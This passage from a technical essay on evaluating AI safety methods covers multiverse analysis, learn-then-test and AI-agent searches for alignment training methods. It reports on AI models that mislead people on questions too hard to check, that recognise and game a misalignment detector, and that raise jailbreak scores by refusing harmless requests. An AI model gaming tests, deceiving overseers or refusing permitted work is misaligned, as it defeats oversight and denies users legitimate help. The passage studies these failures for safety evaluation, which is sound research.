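By the second measure, method A has a sensitivity of (0.95 − 0.40)/0.455 = 1.21, and method B has 0. A useless method that scored 0.10 everywhere would also get 0, so the sensitivity means little without the scores. The sensitivity also depends on whether the team counts safe answers or harmful ones. If a method's safety scores are spread evenly from 0.90 to 0.95, its sensitivity is 0.05. If the team counts harmful answers instead, the same results range from 0.05 to 0.10, and the sensitivity is 0.67.

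Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better and that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis. The sensitivity formula also contains a mean, so it needs weights. The highest and lowest results do not require weights, but they depend on which configurations the team considers reasonable.

### Options that are not equivalent

A real effect can be obscured in a multiverse when bad analyses far outnumber sound ones, and Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* how quickly this can happen. If a team includes five choices with two options each, and one option in every pair is clearly worse, only one combination in 32 (3%) avoids all the bad options. With three options per choice and only one good one, it is one in 243.

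They demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation directly increased depression with a standardised effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for extreme values. The median effect over these 1,216 analyses was 0.01, and only 27% were significant. One reason was that some analyses controlled for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in the simulated data. This distorted the relationship between the two, and these analyses tended to find that inflammation *reduced* depression. Many analyses also relied on a single blood marker, which was a poor measure of inflammation.

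Del Giudice and Gangestad divide choices into three classes:

- *Equivalent* options should give the same answer apart from chance, such as several common cut-offs for extreme values. They belong in one multiverse.
- *Non-equivalent* options differ in a known way, and theory or evidence favours one of them. Researchers should drop the worse options or analyse them separately.
- *Uncertain* options may differ, but nobody knows which is better. Each gets its own multiverse, and researchers should treat the results as exploratory.

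In the simulation, this left two multiverses of six analyses each. One controlled for fatigue and the other did not, because a real researcher might not know what causes fatigue.

Del Giudice and Gangestad say researchers must justify each classification openly, with theory or evidence, to guard against dropping results because they are inconvenient. In the example, they judged the blood markers by how well the markers agreed with each other and with a related gene, not by whether the markers predicted depression. Similarly, a safety team can reject a judge because it disagrees with human readers, but not because it gives the new defence a low score.

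Many choices in how to measure safety are non-equivalent. A harm score that counts words like "illegal" is worse than a judge that assesses what the answer means. The first version of TAR scored about 25% on the usual multiple-choice test but above 45% in the chat format. Averaging nine variations of the usual test with one chat test would give about 27%. That average would almost hide the surviving knowledge, which is a real danger, just as the bad analyses in the simulation hid a real effect.

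The team may leave out a condition in which the method would have to work if that condition cannot occur, but not because it is unwise. A customer's learning rate may be a foolish choice for training a tax model, but if customers use it, a low safety score at that rate is a fact about the method. In a psychology study, a bad analysis can be discarded because each analysis is another attempt to estimate the same effect, whereas a customer's learning rate doesn't estimate anything.

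Some choices remain uncertain, as when two judges agree equally well with human readers but disagree with each other, or when a developer doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. Separate results for each judge and each kind of attack let readers see a weakness that a single summary would hide. Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale, so a team should expect many uncertain cases.

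### When one method is better everywhere

Once the team has a sensible set of configurations, it can ask whether the disagreement over weights makes any difference. For any weights p(c), the difference between the average scores of two methods X and Y is

Σ p(c) · [S_X(c) − S_Y(c)]

If X scores higher than Y in every configuration, X *dominates* Y. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, so X has the higher average whatever the weights are. X also has the higher worst-case score, and its threshold probability is at least as high as Y's for any threshold.

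Some real conclusions come close to this standard. When the SPQR benchmark varied the learning rate of harmless fine-tuning, the ranking of the safety methods stayed the same, so it doesn't depend on which of the tested rates is most common. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of whether news outlets report more on China when their country trades more with it. The estimated effect was positive in all 144 combinations, although in some the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero. The choice of weights therefore affects the strength of the estimate but not its direction.

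Dominance is simplest to check for settings that both methods share, such as the customer's learning rate or the type of attack. A penalty strength exists only in the penalty method, so the developer must either fix it before the comparison or show that the method, even at its worst penalty strength, beats the rival's best configuration.

Noise can hide dominance. Suppose a method is truly 10 points better than its rival in each of 60 configurations, and the noise in every score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise in each difference then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the method will appear worse in about five configurations. The team should rerun those with new seeds and prompts, along with some of the configurations where the method looked better. Rerunning only the unfavourable results would bias the comparison towards the method, because results that favoured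 it by chance would go uncorrected.

### The weights that would reverse the verdict

Methods A and B don't dominate each other. Method A is better by 0.20 in its one good configuration and worse by 0.35 in the other nine. If the good configuration has weight w, method A has the higher average when

0.20 · w > 0.35 · (1 − w)

which means that w is more than 0.35/0.55, or 64%. The teams no longer need to agree on ten weights. They only need to decide whether the good configuration has more or less than 64% of the total. If the company makes that configuration the default and 80% of customers never change it, A is better. If customers choose freely among the ten, B almost certainly is.

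The ranking of methods C and D is easier to reverse. Method D had the higher average when its bad configurations carried 10% of the weight. It scores 15 points more than C in its good configurations and 50 fewer in its bad ones, so its average falls below C's once the bad ones carry more than 15/65, or 23%, of the weight. A company would need good usage records to rule out a weight that high, particularly if its customers' habits are changing.

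The reversal point also depends on how serious a failure is. If an unsafe configuration causes K extra units of harm, as in the earlier comparison of C and D, method D causes more harm than method C when its bad configurations have a weight above

15 / (65 + K)

This is 23% when K is 0, 9% when K is 100, and 1.4% when K is 1,000. Two teams that agree about the customers may still disagree about the method because they disagree about K.

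With more groups of configurations, the reversal point becomes a boundary. If we add the eleventh configuration, where method A scores 0.40 and method B scores 0, and give it weight h, method A has the higher average when

0.55w + 0.75h > 0.35

A needs h to be above 39% if w is 10%, but only above 25% if w is 30%. A team can plot this boundary and let readers mark where they think the real weights lie.

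### Sets of priors

Teams that can't agree on one prior may still agree on a set of priors. They can then use robust Bayesian analysis, which means accepting a conclusion only if it holds for every prior in the set.

The two ways of spreading equal weight across learning rates put 9% and 33% of the total on the working range. Suppose a method scores 0.90 in that range and 0.30 outside it. Its average is 0.35 under the first prior and 0.50 under the second. A rival that scores 0.60 at every rate is better under both priors and under any mixture of them, because the first method's average under a mixture lies between 0.35 and 0.50. The teams can therefore rank the two methods without agreeing on a scale. If the rival scored 0.45 at every rate, they would still need to agree, because it would be better under the first prior and worse under the second.

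Another useful set starts with a best guess p₀ and allows a share ε of the weight to be wrong in any way at all:

p = (1 − ε) · p₀ + ε · q

where q can be any distribution. The smallest possible lead of one method over another is then

(1 − ε) · (lead under p₀) + ε · (smallest lead in any configuration)

With equal weights, method B leads method A by 0.295 on average and trails it by 0.20 at worst, so B stays ahead as long as less than 60% of the weight is wrong. Method D leads method C by 8.5 points under the company's original weights but trails it by 50 at worst, so an error in 15% of the weight is enough to put C ahead. Setting ε, the share of the weight that may be wrong, to 0 gives the ordinary average, while setting it to 1 allows every possible prior, so that only a method that is better everywhere is sure to win.

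The calculation should use the difference between the methods, because separate ranges can mislead. Suppose one defence's score falls from 0.90 to 0.50 as the learning rate rises, and another scores 0.05 lower at every rate. If any weights are allowed, the first defence's average can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90, and the second's anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the first defence leads by 0.05 whenever both are averaged with the same weights.

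Sometimes the set contains some priors that favour method A and others that favour method B. If the weight on A's good configuration could be anywhere from 5% to 70%, A's average could be from 0.43 to 0.79, while B's is 0.75. A company that can wait should find out more about that weight. A company that has to decide now could choose the method with the higher minimum average, which is B. This rule is cautious, and a company following it would reject A even if the teams thought weights near 70% were the most likely.

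The teams also have to agree on a set of priors. That is usually easier than agreeing on a single prior, because each team can include its own. But a set that includes every team's prior may be too wide to support any conclusion.

### Extreme bounds

Economists have seen what happens when the set is very wide. In 1983, Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis for regressions in which nobody knows which control variables belong. The analyst runs the regression with every allowed combination of control variables and records the lowest and highest estimates of the effect, usually with a margin for sampling error. If the bounds have opposite signs, the analyst calls the effect fragile. Linde and colleagues list extreme bounds analysis among the methods related to multiverse analysis.

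The bounds on method B's lead over method A are −0.20 and 0.35. Because they have opposite signs, the conclusion that B is better is fragile, and it would be just as fragile if B led in 999 of 1,000 configurations. Critics usually object that extreme bounds are too wide to support any conclusion, and almost every variable in Sala-i-Martin's growth data failed the test.

Adding configurations can widen the bounds but never narrow them, even when the results differ only because of noise. For the method that is truly 10 points better than its rival everywhere, with noise of about 7 points in each difference, the measured lead would typically range from about −6 to 26 points across 60 configurations and from about −12 to 32 across 600. More testing would make the conclusion look less certain, even though it would give a more precise estimate of the average lead.

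Wide bounds show how much freedom a researcher had to choose a result. If a published lead of 20 points lies at the top of a range that starts at −12, readers have good reason to ask how the researcher chose that configuration. The lower bound also matters if an opponent can pick the configuration. For other uses, a team can make the bounds more informative by naming the configurations at each end. The lower bound of −0.20 for method B comes from a single configuration, and naming it lets readers judge how much weight it deserves.

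## How can settings be chosen when the failure that matters cannot be measured?

Averages, tuning curves and multiverse analyses all require a score S(c) for each configuration c, but some failures can't be scored. For example, if a model misleads people only on questions too hard for them to check, nobody can count how often it does so. A developer who still has to pick a penalty strength or a learning rate needs a substitute measure T(c), such as the model's honesty on easier questions.

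### What a substitute is worth

Suppose that true scores and substitute scores are jointly normal across configurations, with correlation ρ. A developer who tries k configurations and keeps the one with the highest substitute score improves on a random pick by an average of

ρ · κ · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and κ is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With 20 configurations and a σ of 15 points, choosing with a perfect measure (ρ = 1) gains 28 points over a random choice. Choosing with a substitute that has a correlation of 0.3 gains about 8, and a substitute with no correlation gives no gain, however many configurations the developer tries. If the correlation is −0.3, tuning makes the model about 8 points worse than a random choice would. This could happen if the settings that best remove visible lies also teach the model to lie in situations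 that nobody checks.

The developer can't calculate ρ without the true scores. They could estimate it on questions that people can check, but would then have to assume that the same relationship holds for the rest.

### Questions that people cannot check

*Elicitation* means getting a model to report what it knows. Training on human judgements can teach a model to repeat people's mistakes, or to write false claims that people find convincing. Researchers have proposed two alternatives. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no known answers and looks for a pattern inside the model that has the properties expected of truth.

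One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each claim into two prompts that ask whether it is true, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then trains a probe, a simple formula that converts the model's internal activations on each prompt into a probability. The training minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" prompt and p₋ the probability for the "No" prompt. The first term is small when the two add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracks truth perfectly gets a loss of 0. But a probe that accepts every left-wing claim and rejects every right-wing one also gets a loss of 0, whether or not the claims are true. A developer who chose settings by the lowest loss couldn't tell these probes apart.

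Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests made such methods look better than they are because the test data lacked three difficulties common in real tasks. They built datasets with each difficulty and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods only prompted the model, including one that repeatedly gave the model its own earlier answers as examples. Others trained probes, using CCS, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most) or easy comparisons of numbers. The team also tried two new methods, one combining CCS with training on easy questions and the other pooling the scores of several probes.

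One difficulty is that the model may represent something else more strongly than truth. The team took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. Methods did worse when the model represented the added feature strongly, and the character's agreement was the strongest feature tested. On a collection of politicians' statements and similar claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning, although the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Pooling PCA probes avoided that mistake but made a similar one on comments from a news site.

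The training examples may also be nearly all of one kind. The team trained methods to spot malicious computer commands using sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Imbalance could hurt PCA, which looks for the directions in which activations vary most. If safety adds +1 or −1 to the activations in some direction, the variance in that direction is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of safe examples. This is 1 for a balanced set, 0.04 when 99% are safe and 0 when all are, so in the unbalanced sets almost any other feature will vary more. In the experiment, unbalanced sets often made unsupervised methods worse, though they did poorly even on the balanced set, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer.

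Some questions also have no answer that the model could know. The team mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method should give these judgements scores near the middle, but many methods gave scores that were at least as confident for the politics as for the maths. The method that reused the model's own answers marked every liberal position as correct.

No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The two new ideas helped only some of the time. The tests left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, and some of the datasets were artificial. In the one that mixed maths and politics, for example, some methods only learned to tell the two subjects apart.

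Even in this study, Canavan and colleagues needed correct answers to choose two of the settings. The first was which layer of the model to probe, and they used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. The second was which end of the probe's scale means "true", which unsupervised training doesn't determine. They chose the end that ranked the statements more accurately. Without any answers, a user would have to guess, and if the probe ranks a true statement above a false one 90% of the time, a wrong guess would reduce that to 10%. Reusing the layer from the maths problems could instead have made some methods look worse than they are, because a different layer might have worked better for the malicious commands. But a user without labelled commands couldn't find that layer.

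The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives the example of using these methods to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If such a method doesn't work, people may not find out until it fails catastrophically.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

Suppose a developer has an imperfect test for the hidden failure. They could use it to decide which finished models to keep, or make passing it part of the training objective. Matt MacDermott showed how much this choice matters with an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). A developer has a long list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

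Out of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. So if the developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. In general,

P(aligned | pass) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

where π is the share of ideas that give an aligned model, a is the share of aligned models that pass, and b is the share of misaligned models that pass. Since 18% of all models pass, the developer will need between five and six attempts on average.

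Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, so a tiny change in weights will turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably find that change, because it is much smaller than the change needed to make the model aligned. Then b rises to nearly 1, almost every model passes, and only about 10% of those that pass are aligned. The 10% depends on how training behaves, so it isn't certain, whereas the 50% follows directly from the assumptions.

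Selecting models that pass a test helps little if the test is poor. If π is 1% and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests would help if their errors were independent. In the original example, a model that passed two independent tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned, although the developer would need about 11 attempts to get a model that passed both. If the same misaligned models pass both tests, the second test adds nothing.

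*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that some measures are more useful for training than held back for testing. The formula shows when this could be right. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but also raises b, the share of misaligned models that pass. A passing model is then more likely to be aligned than under pure selection as long as b stays below about 39%. To estimate b, the developer needs models known to be misaligned, and these may not resemble the misaligned models that training will produce.

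### How repeated selection wears out a test

Tuning is less innocent than picking ideas at random, and there are three ways in which it can lose the advantage of selection.

The developer may learn from failures by trying variations on ideas that nearly passed. Some of these variations will pass because they fit the test better, without making the model more aligned. If this raises b from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%. At 90%, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones and the test is worthless. MacDermott accepts that people can overfit to a validation test, but says this is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to a training objective.

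The developer may also keep the highest-scoring model instead of the first one that passes. Suppose 1% of misaligned models recognise the test and get a perfect score, which no aligned model does. Only 0.9% of all ideas produce such a model, so a developer who stops at the first pass will rarely meet one. But a developer who keeps the highest score will end up with one if the search includes any. The chance that it does is 9% after 10 attempts, 60% after 100 and 99% after 500. The best-scoring of 500 models therefore has at most a 1% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for a model picked without any test. If the developer can measure the true score, the expected best of k trials always improves as k grows, but if the developer uses a substitute, more trials can make the result worse.

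Lastly, the ideas may succeed or fail together. A commenter under the post points out that alignment could be so easy that many ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But a long run of failures suggests that none of the ideas work, in which case any model that passes is misaligned. A model that passes on the tenth attempt, after nine failures, has a 21% chance of being aligned, and one that passes on the twentieth, after nineteen failures, has a 4% chance. A report of a passing model should therefore include how many models failed before it.

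### Learn, then test

A developer can search as much as they like if they keep some test cases out of the search and use them only to check the result. *Learn-then-test*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability via Hyperparameter Selection*, review the procedure and its extensions, and Farzaneh (2025), in *From Tuning to Guarantees*, sets out the steps:

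1. Find some promising configurations by any kind of search, then fix the list of candidates.
2. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, α, and the acceptable risk of approving a bad configuration, δ.
3. Run every candidate on fresh test cases.
4. Calculate a p-value for each candidate, which limits how likely such a good result would be if the true failure rate were above α.
5. Approve the candidates whose p-values are at most δ divided by the number of candidates. This division is the Bonferroni correction.

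The chance that the procedure approves any configuration with a failure rate above α is then at most δ.

If a candidate has no failures in n independent tests, its p-value is (1 − α)^n, by the same reasoning as for sixty configurations without a failure. Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a configuration fails less than 5% of the time (α = 0.05). With a single candidate, the p-value must be at most 0.05, which takes 59 clean tests. With 20 candidates, it must be at most 0.0025, so each candidate needs 117 clean tests to pass. All 20 can be tested on the same 117 cases.

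The extra tests make it much less likely that an unacceptable candidate passes by luck. Suppose all 20 candidates fail 6% of the time, so none of them is acceptable. If each is tested 59 times, the chance that at least one passes every test is 41%. With 117 tests each, it is about 1.4%.

The number of tests grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 194 for a list of 1,000. It grows much faster as the acceptable failure rate falls. To show that one of 20 configurations fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the developer would need to test it about 60,000 times without a failure. The number of tests also depends on the formula for the p-value. Farzaneh gives a more general one, exp(−2n(α − r)²), for an observed failure rate r below α. It works for any score between 0 and 1, but for pass-or-fail tests with no failures it would require 600 and 1,199 tests instead of 59 and 117.

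A strict procedure also rejects good configurations. One that fails only 1% of the time has a 31% chance of passing 117 tests without a failure. The developer can allow some failures in exchange for more tests, or use *fixed-sequence testing*, which orders the candidates before the test and checks them one at a time at the full 5% level, stopping at the first that doesn't qualify. If the developer's favourite comes first, it needs only 59 tests without a failure. A bad order may leave nothing approved, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Prior beliefs about configurations are therefore much less dangerous here than in an average score, where a wrong prior changes the result.

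The guarantee applies to an average, but an extension of the method covers the probability of meeting a threshold. Farzaneh gives the example of a wireless network in which at least 90% of users must have a delay below 10 milliseconds.

### When the guarantee lapses

Learn-then-test assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, so its result applies only to the mixture of requests that was tested. Suppose a configuration fails on 1% of ordinary requests and on 60% of requests that use role-play to disguise a harmful purpose. If role-play makes up 2% of the test cases, the overall failure rate is 2.2%, and approving the configuration is justified. If role-play grows to 20% of requests after release, the failure rate rises to 12.8%. An attacker who uses only role-play will succeed 60% of the time.

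The guarantee also covers only failures that the test can detect. If a judge misses half of all failures, a configuration approved under a 5% limit can have a true failure rate as high as 10%. If the test uses a substitute measure, the procedure can show that the chosen configuration reliably scores well on that measure, but not that the measure tracks the failure that matters.

Two common practices also break the guarantee. One is adjusting a setting after no candidate passes and testing again on the same cases, which makes those cases part of the search. The other is retraining an approved model with a new seed without testing it again. RepNoise's seed results show why the new test is needed.

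### Ten failures and a search by AI agents

Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents produced the 1,601 methods mentioned earlier, ran a much larger search than a human team could easily manage. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

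(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to win by doing well on only some of the tests. A method that closed 50% of the gap on two tests and 2% on the third would get 17%, while an ordinary average would give it 34%.

The agents knew the names of the tests but never saw the questions. For each failure, the team took the leading method that did best on the held-out test and tested it further. The chosen methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained model almost everywhere in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Petri is the cleaner test because the team had not used it to choose any of these methods. But the gains were far from complete. In the main run on sycophancy, the best method closed 26% of the gap.

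When the researchers repeated the search with only one test for the agents to improve on, that test quickly became a poor guide to performance on others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, the winner closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two tests it had not been selected on, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents were each given a different test. All three improved on their own test, but their winners' average change on the other measures was close to zero. The agents couldn't see the questions or train on them, so selection and well-aimed guesses were enough to produce gains that didn't carry over.

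Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise the score. On one jailbreak test, methods the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those it accepted. The check on general ability was looser and could miss a drop of about 11 points. The winning methods made models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

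For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. We would expect this if the top half of the ranking mostly reflects a better fit to the tests. But four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell, and the team presents it as an open question. If the pattern holds, a developer loses little by accepting any method above a good threshold, and avoids the risks of selecting for the highest score.

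### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

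Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were unequal. The human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, and the winner's curse inflated the agents' best score. The team trained each human idea with three seeds, but the appendices don't report repeated runs of the ten winning methods with different seeds or slightly different settings. The tests on larger models are the closest substitute, because a method that worked only through a lucky seed would probably have failed on a second model. But they don't show how much a learning rate or penalty strength could change before the protection disappeared.

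Other results in the study suggest that such reruns would be worth doing. One of the lucky reruns that the team flagged as cheating reached the top three of its ranking. When the team repeated entire searches for a method against sycophancy, the results varied by more than the 6 to 9 points that separated results under different working conditions for the agents.

In a final experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, while the released model scored 72%. The agents were optimising the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier audits, where the search did not use Petri.

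### When new seeds pick a different winner

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, ran the check missing from the ten winning methods. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tune neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The agent trained each configuration once and used the results to choose what to try next. After it finished, the researchers retrained the leading configurations with ten new seeds. They accepted an improvement only if the new mean beat the default configuration by at least two standard deviations of the default's variation across seeds and every run met the safety rules.

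In one task, the spacecraft had to reach a target. The best of 57 single runs used a network 640 units wide and missed by 0.094 metres on average. With new seeds, a network of width 512 gave more consistent results, missing by 0.101 metres, so it replaced the original winner. In the other task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and a lower score was better:

| Network width | Mean over ten new seeds | Standard deviation |
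|---|---|---|
| 128 (best single run, 0.33) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The narrower network had the best score in the search but could rarely repeat it. The new seeds changed which configuration was best, but not whether tuning had worked, because the default configurations scored about 4 metres on the first task and 8.5 on the second.

The researchers also returned each of the agent's changes to its default value, one at a time, to see which mattered. In the first task, four of the nine changes seemed to make no difference. But resetting all four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so the separate tests had missed an interaction between them.

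These checks worked because the simulator could measure distances and collisions directly. Retraining a model ten times would show how much a substitute measure varies with the seed, but not whether the substitute is the right one.
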